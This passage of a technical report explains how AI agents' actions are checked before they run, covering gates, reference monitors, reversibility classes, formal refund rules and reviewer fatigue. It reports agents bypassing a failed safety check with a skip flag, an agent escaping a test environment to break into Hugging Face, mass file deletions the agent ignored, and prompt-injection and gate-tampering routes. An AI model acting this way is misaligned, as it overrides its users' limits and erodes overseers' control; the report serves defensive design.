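# Checking AI agents' actions before they run: formal verification, human approval and deployment standards

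## What a check before execution is and what it can stop

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing actions, step by step, in software or in the physical world. It may run commands on a computer, issue refunds, send email or change customer records. A pre-execution check is any procedure that decides, before an action or a whole plan has any effect, whether it may run. Organisations have long used such checks on people. A bank, for example, holds a large transfer until a second employee signs it. An AI agent proposes actions quickly, and nobody can fully predict what it will propose next.

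### The agent loop and the gate

A language model on its own produces only text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns that text into action. Ordinary software around the model sends it the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. For example, a call might name the shell tool and give a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the call, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer, and one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

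The model never touches a file or a bank account directly. An action is only text until the software carries out the model's request, so the action can be checked before it runs. Every action must first pass through the gate, the component that applies the check and enforces the verdict. The rules the gate applies are called the policy.

model proposes an action → gate checks it → software runs it → result returns to the model

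Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real case of the kind a gate has to judge. Auto mode is a setting of the company's coding agent in which a second model approves actions in the user's place. In this case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, stored either on the developer's own machine (a local branch) or on a server that colleagues share (a remote branch). The agent listed the remote branches, matched their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete the ones that matched.

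At that moment, the text of the command already shows that it would delete branches on a shared server. A query to the server would show who last worked on each branch, when, and whether that work ever reached the main version of the project. In the conversation, the user named no branch and never mentioned the server. Anthropic's reasons for blocking the action depend on both the command and the conversation. The request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. A check that used only the command could not distinguish this deletion from one the user had specified.

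### What only a check before execution can do

Developers also make agents safer in other ways. They test an agent on sample tasks before release, which measures how often it fails but doesn't show whether a particular pending action, such as a deletion, is safe. They train the model to behave well, which makes it propose bad actions less often. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the safety report published with the model in June 2026, rates the model as better aligned than other developers' models but says it still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. Developers also monitor logs after the agent acts, which helps them repair any damage that can be undone.

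Monitoring can also be too slow. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The agent was rebuilding a testing environment that contained junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders stored elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent mistook them for ordinary folders, followed them into the working files and damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case outside software development the next month, in which an agent reportedly deleted a finished season from a production server.

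A good backup would have made either loss repairable, and backups are often cheaper than checks. But a backup can't recall an email or a password that has reached a stranger. Only a check before execution can prevent an effect that nothing can undo. Few agent actions have such effects. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's own model classified 998,481 tool calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions.

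Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, adds a second reason to check early, which he calls silent failure. For example, an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has shifted by one line since the agent read it. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. Later tests catch this only if they cover the damaged region. In Althoubi's trials, edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of files with no error message after a one-line shift. A gate also can't test a doubtful command just by running it. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that work through a command line, rules out such trial runs because the run may itself change the machine or leak data.

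### Why an agent proposes a harmful action

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might propose something dangerous, and a check needs different information to address each one.

An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In another case from Anthropic's log, a deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips the check. Such an action doesn't look hostile, and the same command might be proper in another session. The check therefore has to compare the action with what the user's own words authorise, which is usually less than everything that would serve the goal.

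An agent that makes an honest mistake has the facts wrong, so the checker needs the correct facts. In the case of the 48,000 files, that meant looking up where the junctions led. Other mistakes are visible in the command itself. A one-line rule would have stopped the deletion command that Willison (2025) recorded, which listed three project folders and then `~/`, shorthand for the user's entire home directory.

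The third cause is prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the agent follows them as though the user had written them. A checker can track where each piece of data came from and block a payment to an address copied from a stranger's email. Or it can ignore the origin and compare the action with the user's request. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's secret settings to an outside web address, which fails the comparison because the user didn't ask for it. Comparison is weaker when the attacker changes only a detail of something the user did ask for. Tracking can fail too. *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, acknowledges that a compromised directory can supply the wrong address even though the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly.

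Finally, the agent may pursue aims of its own. Anthropic wrote in its post that it did not see this in practice. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, while working on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It is debatable whether the agent was pursuing an aim of its own. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes the security professor Alan Woodward, who thought the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at the task its operators set. Either way, a checker needs evidence that the agent cannot shape, which means the commands and their effects rather than the agent's explanation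 of them. It also needs a record of earlier actions, since an agent could reach a forbidden result through steps that each look harmless.

A check built for one of these causes can miss the others. Althoubi's verifier for shell commands tests whether the program exists, the syntax is correct and the options are real. It catches 95.8% of invalid commands but also blocks 10% of valid ones. It would allow the branch deletion, because that command was valid.

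### Verdicts and error rates

The simplest gate allows an action or refuses it. Anthropic's system gives the agent a reason for each refusal, so the agent can look for a permitted way to finish the task. A gate can also refer an action to a person, who may know what "old branches" meant. But people who face too many of these requests stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue.

A checker may also abstain because it lacks the evidence to decide. Althoubi's example is the option `--colour` for a search program. The program accepts the British spelling, but the verifier's list of options may lack it, so the verifier abstains. Whoever builds the gate must decide what happens when the checker abstains. Althoubi's gate lets the command run, with a warning at most. For a deletion on a shared server, asking or refusing is the safer default. Such defaults are worth looking for in the code,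 because they can also override a refusal. In the experiment in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), an agent had three attempts per turn to satisfy the verifier, after which its last proposal ran anyway.

*Kairos* (2026), a monitor that sits where the agent's data enters and leaves the machine, adds the option of holding an action. For example, it can hold an outgoing message while the agent carries on, then release or drop the message once there is more evidence. This works only when the agent can continue without the result. A request to fetch a web page must be allowed or blocked before the agent continues, because the agent needs the page.

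Two rates describe how often a check errs. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through (the false-negative rate), and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops (the false-positive rate). Neither shows whether the work gets done, so researchers also use the safe success rate: the share of tasks completed correctly with no rule broken on the way. Sah and colleagues compute it over n tasks as

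SSR = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ · (1 − Vᵢ)

where Rᵢ is 1 if task i ended correctly and 0 otherwise, and Vᵢ is 1 if the agent broke at least one rule during it.

Suppose an agent works through 100 tasks of ten actions each, and 20 of the tasks each contain one dangerous action. That makes 20 dangerous actions and 980 harmless ones. A gate stops 18 of the dangerous actions and 49 of the harmless ones, so its miss rate is 2/20, or 10%, and its false-alarm rate is 49/980, or 5%. Even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%, nearly three quarters of the gate's stops (49 of 67) are false alarms, because harmless actions are so much more common.

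Without the gate, the agent reaches the correct result in 70 of the 80 harmless tasks and in all of the other 20, but it breaks a rule in each of those 20. With the gate, it finds a permitted route in 6 of the 18 tasks where the gate rightly refuses an action. False alarms cause it to fail 4 tasks that would otherwise have ended well.

| Outcome of 100 tasks | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
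| Correct, no rule broken | 70 | 72 |
| Correct, but a rule broken | 20 | 2 |
| Not completed correctly | 10 | 26 |

The gate has prevented 18 of 20 harmful actions, but the safe success rate has risen only from 70% to 72%. Sah and colleagues found the same problem in a much more severe form when they tested two small open models on simulated airline and retail requests. Checking stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but safe success stayed under 5% in most settings, partly because the agents rarely recovered from a refusal. Today's leading agents are far more capable and may recover more often, but their recovery rate has to be measured separately from the share of harmful actions the gate stops.

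### Specifications, properties and proofs

A program cannot apply a rule that a colleague could follow, such as "don't delete other people's work", until someone restates it in terms of things the program can read. Formal methods are the part of computer science concerned with restating rules this way with mathematical precision. A specification is a policy or requirement written in a formal language that a program can check. For example, it might require that no action delete a remote branch unless the user has named that branch.

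This rule is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a specific step, so a gate can enforce the rule by blocking that step. "The agent eventually deletes the old branches" is not a safety property, because the agent could always delete them later and so no step violates it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, represents a plan as a sequence of actions π = (a₁, …, aₙ) and a safety property as a formula φ in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. π ⊨ φ means that the plan satisfies the property. A check that has the whole plan can test this before a₁ runs, but a gate that sees one action at a time has to keep track of the earlier actions.

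A precondition is what must be true before a particular action may run. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, puts the idea in one line, with R(a) as the set of requirements for action a:

Supported(a) ⟺ for every r in R(a), r is established before a

For a branch deletion, R(a) might contain "the branch's work is in the main version" and "the user named this branch". An agent that deletes the branch and checks these conditions only afterwards fails, even if the branch turns out to be obsolete. The best of the ten agent set-ups in the benchmark got 67.2% of cases entirely right, which is a reason to have the gate test preconditions instead of trusting the agent to do so.

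A proof can cover every case, including those that testing leaves out. Suppose a policy caps an agent's total payments at $500. The gate keeps a running total T, which starts at 0, and allows a payment x only if T + x ≤ 500. A tester could try a million sequences of payments, find no breach, and still not know for certain that the untested sequences are safe. A short proof covers them all. T starts within the cap. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate either refuses it, leaving T unchanged, or allows it, which it does only if the new total is at most 500. So if T is within the cap before a proposal, it is within the cap afterwards. The total therefore never exceeds $500, whatever payments the agent proposes and in whatever order.

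The proof holds only if every payment goes through the gate and the gate handles payments one at a time. It does not cover whether $500 was a sensible cap or who receives the money. *Agenra* has the same limit on a larger scale. Its core has proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but it cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy.

### The reference monitor

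Since the 1970s, a principle of computer security has been that every access request must be checked before it is allowed. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but an expert panel told it that no commercial system could withstand a malicious user. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor as the remedy. Whenever a program tries to access data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the request against a table. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might access, and each cell lists the permissions, such as read or write.

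Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) made three demands of this mechanism: the system must always invoke it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. The study treats the third demand as meaning that the mechanism can be proved correct. The panel wanted proof because it distrusted attack tests. When hired attackers fail to break in, Anderson wrote, the only conclusion is that the system's security is unknown. He also showed that Honeywell's GCOS III operating system fell short, because it suspended its memory checks while acting on a user's behalf and, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too big to analyse fully.

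All three demands also apply to agents, and builders can fail to meet each of them. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach, applies only to the built-in shell tool; tools from outside servers have to supply their own safeguards. A gate with the same coverage would miss actions taken through those outside tools. *AgentBouncer* (2026) closes such gaps by intercepting the requests that running programs make to the core of the operating system, so it also covers what a script does after it starts. An agent that can edit files may also be able to tamper with its own gate by changing the gate's settings. *Agenra* therefore lets the agent request actions but never change the policy or issue approvals.

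Smallness is the hardest requirement to meet. A short program that compares commands with rules can meet it, but many gates now rely on a language model for difficult cases, and a model with billions of parameters is too large. *AgentBouncer* uses ordinary code to intercept requests and a model to decide those that its preset profile does not cover. A proof could show that the code intercepts every request, but not that the model decides correctly.

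The table in Anderson's design also records only whether a user may do something. In the branch case, the developer was allowed to delete remote branches, and the agent was using the developer's access. The deletion should have depended on whether the developer wanted it, which no table written in advance contains. *Kairos* concludes that a gate that can only allow or refuse must err towards either blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through. Which error is preferable depends on what the action could destroy.

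## Sorting actions by how much checking they need

Most of what an agent does needs little or no checking. An agent that handles refunds may look up hundreds of orders for every account it deletes. If a gate checked both actions equally, it would either delay the lookups or let the deletion through with too little checking. Before writing any rules, the builder therefore has to list what the agent can do and decide how much checking each kind of action gets.

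### Listing the actions

The list starts with the agent's tools, but one tool often needs several entries because its arguments change what it does. For example, a refund tool can return $5 to the customer's card or send $5,000 to a stranger's. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) catalogued 536 agent tools and judged that 333 (62%) change nothing. They labelled 115 of the other 203 irreversible. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and the figures cover available tools, not how often agents call them. By default, an unclassified tool goes into the strictest class, which is a sensible rule for any such list.

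Each entry then needs to be judged on reversibility (whether anyone can undo the action) and impact (how much damage the action does if it is wrong). Huang and Zhou (2026) use these terms in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by reversibility and suggest a default for each. An action with no effect, such as looking up an order, may run freely. If an action is restorable, the agent may act and then notify someone. For a compensable action, which a further step can make good at a known, limited cost, the agent should ask first or draw on a budget approved in advance. If recovery needs a person or an outside process, the agent should ask every time. It should never take an irreversible action on its own authority.

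Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for calling an action restorable: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An action can have an undo command and still not meet them. For example, a public post can be deleted, but it fails the last condition once people have read it, because they still know what it said.

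Reversibility alone is a poor guide to how much checking an action needs. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for a sequence of steps π that would undo a proposed action and scores the sequence by its weakest step u:

φ(π) = min φ(u), for u in π

A step that restores the old state scores up to 1, a step that leaves a loss such as a cancellation fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The gate blocked any change that scored below 0.80. On simulated airline requests, the average task score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of six models. On retail requests it fell for five of the six, in one case from 0.46 to 0.21. A shop's customers often want changes that are awkward to reverse, and the gate's scoring did not reflect how little harm most of these changes could do.

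### A worked example

The table below sorts ten actions of a refund agent at an online shop, using both judgements. The dollar limits are only illustrations.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Harm if wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Nothing to undo | Very low | Run freely |
| Add an internal note to the order | Yes | Very low | Run freely |
| Email the customer about the order | No | Low, if the recipient and contents are right | Machine check |
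| Cancel an order that has not shipped | Mostly, by placing it again | Low | Machine check |
| Refund up to $50 to the original card | Only if the customer pays it back | Low | Machine check |
| Refund more than $50 to the original card | Only if the customer pays it back | Medium | Human approval |
| Change the delivery address | Until the parcel ships | Medium: a thief may get the goods | Human approval |
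| Delete a customer's account | Only from a backup | High | Human approval |
| Send the customer list to an outside address | No | Very high | Never allowed |
| Raise the agent's own refund limit | Yes | Very high | Never allowed |

Nobody can recall an email, so under Waghmare and Sufi's defaults a person would have to authorise each one. But after a mistaken status update, the shop usually has to do no more than apologise, and a program can confirm that the recipient is the customer on the order and that the message contains no other customer's details. Anyone could reset the refund limit in seconds, by contrast, but the checks on refunds would be ineffective while it was raised. Anthropic likewise includes changes to the agent's own permission settings among the actions that auto mode blocks by default. "Never allowed" applies only to the agent, so an employee can still change the refund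 limit.

### Changing the system instead of adding a check

A builder can often reduce how much checking an action needs by changing what happens around it. This may take less work than building a better checker, and it also helps with mistakes the checker would miss.

A spending limit is the simplest example. Suppose an agent makes 50 refunds a day, averaging $20, and one of them is wrong. Mistakes cost about $20 a day, and a person spending two minutes on each refund would take 100 minutes to check them all. A cap of $1,500 a day allows the usual $1,000 in refunds and limits the loss on the worst day to $1,500.

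A sandbox similarly limits the damage, so a command that needs checking on the live server can run freely if it can reach only a disposable copy of the project. Huang and Zhou recommend nesting such limits, from a sandbox around the process out to caps on the number of requests and the total budget.

In a dry run, the gate checks what an action would do before allowing it to take effect. A refund system can calculate the amount and show the recipient without paying. For shell commands, which rarely have a preview, *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that executes the command, reports the effects to a second model and keeps the resulting state only if that model approves. Running a command this way is safe only if nothing can leave the test environment, and it can still miss delayed effects, such as a script the command schedules for the next startup.

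Staging keeps changes in a waiting area until someone accepts them. The refund agent could add refunds to a queue, and a separate program holding the payment password would release them. This separation is essential because an agent with its own credential for the final step can skip the approval, as *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for human approvals, points out. That design gives the credential only to the component that checks for approval. Delayed sending is staging with a timer. An email that waits ten minutes in an outbox can be cancelled during that time, but the delay helps only if a person or program looks for mistakes before it ends.

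A snapshot saves an earlier state so that someone can restore it, but restoring it can erase later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the snapshot erased the colleague's edit every time, while merging the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

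### What 290 reports of damaged files show

File damage is the best-documented case for containment and undo. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. The collection shows how agents misuse files, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do, because people tend to report the worst cases.

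In reports of harm or attacks with a known outcome, 40% of the losses were at least partly unrecoverable. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. The damage extended beyond the project in 42% of cases, reaching system files, the user's other files or secrets such as passwords. This weakens a common argument for letting agents edit freely, that version control keeps the old copies. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, allows edits inside the project without consulting its classifier, partly because version control makes them reviewable. But Zhong and colleagues note that version control misses files outside the project and files the user has told it to ignore, and that an agent can delete the version history.

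Failures of user review were a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions through automatically, often by turning off all prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action (some reports are in both groups). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

Zhong and colleagues address this with YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original untouched until the user accepts the change. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state. Undo doesn't help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before any command opens a protected path. In the table's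 terms, most file changes move from one-by-one approval to running freely with a single review at the end, while reading a password still needs human approval.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the user could still reject the changes. A program played the user, so the test doesn't show whether a real person would have done so. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task. Without YoloFS, it succeeded 98% of the time and interrupted the user 0.9 times per task. OpenAI's Codex, using a sandbox, also averaged 0.4 interruptions.

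### Why reviewers sort the same action differently

Even careful reviewers may put the same action in different rows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three reviewers label 125 actions of a coding agent as safe, needing approval or blocked. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. This statistic measures how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

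κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over all items, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the raters use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For example, if 40% of pairs would agree by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means that about 71% agreed.

Turan had a language model play the three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict. He chose many of the actions because they were hard to judge. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe.

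People have produced a similar figure, though. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked three computer science students whether an agent should act in each of 156 scenarios. On the choice between acting and not acting, they reached 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. People agree far more about what a tool does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three annotators reached an alpha of 0.88 when they labelled the kinds of action that 120 tools can perform.

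Much of the disagreement seems to be about how much risk to accept, and some of it is about definitions. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate apps through their screens, treats a mistaken notification as an error that a cancellation message can remedy, while Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. A builder can keep these disputes manageable by recording the facts about each action (what it changes, who can restore it, who will see it) separately from the decision, and by having the person accountable for losses set the limits.

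### Human attention as a budget

Turan argues against sending every doubtful case to a person, comparing a gate that escalates 5 actions a day (refers them to a human reviewer) with one that escalates 500. The second gate's reviewer may be approving out of habit by the three-hundredth harmless request and miss a dangerous one, even though that gate looks safer.

Turan models the reviewer's reliability r after ℓ requests as

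r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request up to the 25th, then gets worse with each one until only 20% are caught from the 65th onwards. At 5 requests a day the reviewer misses nothing. At 500, if the dangerous requests are spread evenly through the day, the formula gives an average catch rate of about 27%.

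The first gate is safer only if it picks the right five actions, because anything it doesn't escalate runs unreviewed. Turan simulated this trade-off on the 125 actions. With C = 25, the fewest dangerous actions (42%) got through when the gate escalated 64% of all actions. When it escalated everything, 57% got through. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, and that curve produces the result. Many dangerous actions got through in both cases because the automatic gate was weak and the actions were hard.

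For the refund agent, this means considering the reviewer's workload when setting the $50 limit. If larger refunds, address changes and deletions already produce 25 requests a day, lowering the limit to $20 adds requests about small refunds and may make the reviewer worse at catching large mistaken ones.

### Common sorting errors

Sorting actions by the tool's name is a mistake when the risk depends on the arguments. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several products, including ChatGPT Actions, whose approvals apply to a tool rather than a particular command. Pochampally's scenarios include a file-removal tool that can either move a thumbnail to the Trash, where it can be restored for 30 days, or delete it permanently. The destination can matter just as much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example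 of uploading code with `git push`, which is routine if the code goes to the team's private repository but a leak if it goes to a public one.

Labels supplied with a tool aren't enough to decide how much checking its actions need. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their own classes, and for 118 of 481 tools the result differed from the draft label. The marks also can't show that an action is compensable, and according to the protocol, they shouldn't be trusted unless they come from a trusted source.

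Another error is an allow rule so broad that it permits almost anything. A user who tires of approving Python scripts may allow every command that starts with `python`, but a Python script can delete files, read passwords or start any other program. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It also found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar programs that permit nearly as much. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on, but a rule that allows one named code formatter still applies.

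Sorting actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up from small permitted steps. Ten $50 refunds to the same customer each pass the machine check in the table, though they total $500. The limit should apply to the customer's running total. Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible has the same limitation, because a model classified each call in isolation.

People miss these combinations too. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants who saw a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, while those who saw a display of the consequences approved 29.

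A gate can treat an action differently depending on what the agent did earlier. Waghmare and Sufi's gate does this to prevent leaks: once the agent has read data, any action that could send data out counts as irreversible unless its destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The gate held that action for approval in all 29 attacks, while a rule that only separated reading from writing held it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate required 1,904 approvals, nine more than the simpler rule. It caught the 11 additional attacks because it treats fetching a web page as a possible leak, since the address an agent requests can itself carry data out.

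## Writing rules that a machine can check

The refund agent's table lists "machine check" as the treatment for several actions but doesn't specify what to check. The builder has to work that out from the company's written policy, one sentence at a time.

### From a sentence to a formula

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's plans and actions against formal rules. One example is an airline's rule that a refund must derive from an existing reservation. *Soteria* expresses this rule as a formula over the agent's trace, which is the record of its tool calls. Each entry in the trace holds the tool's name, the arguments the agent gave it and the result it returned. The rule involves two tools. Lookup takes a reservation number and returns the booking, including the price paid, and Refund takes a reservation number and an amount.

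A first attempt might require a lookup before every refund:

∀ c : Refund. ∃ c′ : Lookup. c′ ≺ c

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", and ≺ means "happened before". The full formula means that for every refund call c, there is at least one lookup call c′ that happened before it.

This version allows a refund it should stop. Suppose the agent looks up reservation A, for which the customer paid $90, and then refunds $900 on reservation B, which it never looked up. The formula still holds because a lookup came before the refund.

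The repair is to tie both calls to the same reservation. Here c.rid is the reservation number in call c, and ∧ means "and":

∀ c : Refund. ∃ c′ : Lookup. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid

Now the agent has to look up B before refunding B, but the amount can still come from anywhere, including the customer's own claim in the chat. He and colleagues' formula therefore adds a condition on the source of the amount:

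∀ c : Refund. ∃ c′ : Lookup. c′.r ⇝ c.amount ∧ c′.rid = c.rid

Here c′.r is the result of the lookup, and ⇝ means that the value on the right depends on data from the left. The formula no longer needs ≺, because data can flow only from a call that has already happened.

Even the published formula has gaps. It would allow a refund of ten times the price paid, because that amount still depends on the lookup. It would also allow a second refund of the same booking. When He and colleagues check a plan, their software records that a value came from the lookup tool, but not which lookup produced it. An agent that had looked up reservations A and B could therefore refund A's price for B.

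Comparing the numbers directly closes these gaps (¬ means "not"):

∀ c : Refund. (∃ c′ : Lookup. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c.amount ≤ c′.r.paid) ∧ ¬(∃ d : Refund. d ≺ c ∧ d.rid = c.rid)

The refund can't exceed the price that the lookup returned for that reservation, and the reservation must have no earlier refund. The last condition also blocks a second partial refund, which some airlines would want to allow. The original sentence is unclear on this point, so the person writing the formula has to ask.

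Rules that are each correct alone can also fail in combination. The airline policy in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) lets business-class customers cancel at any time before they fly but restricts cancellations in economy. *GRADUS* (2026) points out that a customer can avoid the restriction by upgrading an economy booking to business class and then cancelling it. He and colleagues recorded an agent doing this and call it a workaround that the policy does not permit. Yet their own cancellation formula requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class, which a new lookup after the upgrade would provide.

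### What each form of rule can express

The refund formula is one of several forms a rule can take. Simpler forms are easier to read and analyse, but they can express less.

| Form of rule | A refund rule it can express | A refund rule it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or deny list | The agent may use the refund tool | Refunds may not exceed $2,500 |
| Authorisation policy | Refunds may not exceed $2,500 | The agent must look up the reservation first |
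| Temporal rule | The agent must look up the reservation first | A limit that depends on events outside the recorded history |
| Precondition on a tool | Money must go back to the original payment method | The order of calls, unless the gate stores it |

An allow list names the tools, files or addresses an agent may use, and a deny list names those it may not. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes proofs for such lists. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads, and it declares the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The proof shows that a session uses only the declared kinds of access, but the skill can still misuse them. For example, a skill that declares file reading and network use could upload a customer's passport scan without going outside its list.

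Authorisation policies add conditions on who makes a request and with what arguments. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a common choice for writing them. HKU SPACE's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a rule that allows refunds only up to $2,500 and only between 9:00 and 17:00. The rule becomes a "permit" statement with both conditions. The gate refuses any request that no permit covers, and a "forbid" statement overrides every permit. Cedar gives the same answer to the same request, regardless of what happened before (InfoQ, 2026). This makes the rules easy to audit, but Cedar therefore cannot require a lookup before a refund.

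Temporal rules can refer to earlier events. AWS's language Dogwood extends Cedar with conditions on the agent's history, such as a running total or a ban on outside contact after the agent has read confidential data. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can use only the history of its own session. A rule against second refunds would therefore miss a refund from yesterday's session unless a lookup in the current session returns it. *Tether* also objects that an event history doesn't attach lasting labels to files, so a rule can follow copied data only through a fixed number of steps.

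A precondition belongs to a single tool. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example in which an agent tried to refund returned goods to a credit card, although the customer had paid with a gift card. The gate had stored the order's payment history when the agent read it, so it rejected the call and named the gift card as the permitted refund method. The agent explained this to the customer and resubmitted the refund correctly. Tools can also have postconditions, which state what must be true of the result, such as that a payment returns a confirmation number. Because a postcondition is checked after the tool has run, it can reveal a fault but not prevent it. In He and colleagues' system, a failed postcondition stops the whole task, because the tool no longer behaves as the rules assume.

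Some policies require the agent to take an extra action. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a car that must close any window open more than 20% when the air conditioning comes on. If the windows are open 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, its system tells the agent to close the first two. A gate that can only allow or refuse actions could get the same result by refusing to start the air conditioning until those windows are shut. This doesn't work when the required action must come after the one that triggers it, as when an agent must read back every file it writes. He et al. check such rules at the end of the task.

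Some instructions fit none of these forms. *interwhen* (2026) mentions "prioritize customer satisfaction", which a program can't test until someone decides what counts as satisfying a customer.

### How well models translate policies

Writing formulas by hand takes expertise, so developers increasingly have a language model draft them. On the Planetarium benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning, according to a survey by Dantas and colleagues. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%.

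These figures are old. Planetarium and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and today's models are far more capable. The figures also measure a related task, with different material from company policies. In Planetarium, a model writes planning problems, each a starting situation and a goal, in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and a program compares each answer with a correct one. Still, the survey found a similar gap for temporal logic. Syntax was valid more than 90% of the time, but no study got errors of meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks.

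Newer work uses real tools and policies but rarely reports a comparable error rate. He et al. had a model draft rules for three benchmarks and inspected the drafts by hand, ending with 98 formulas. When they later audited their results, they still found rules that were wrong or missing, but they don't say how many.

Yan tested Claude Sonnet 5 on a narrower translation task, labeling what each tool can do so that a rule such as "never delete anything" would apply to the right tools. On 100 new tools, many chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, the model's full set of labels matched the human set for 69%. In Yan's simulation, "never" rules based on such labels failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

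A better model won't resolve an ambiguity in the policy. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system that compiles written policies into gates, measured how often an unprotected agent's changes broke a policy. The rate depended on how one read a clause about user confirmation, and was 36.8% under the more permissive reading.

### Why a proof can give false assurance

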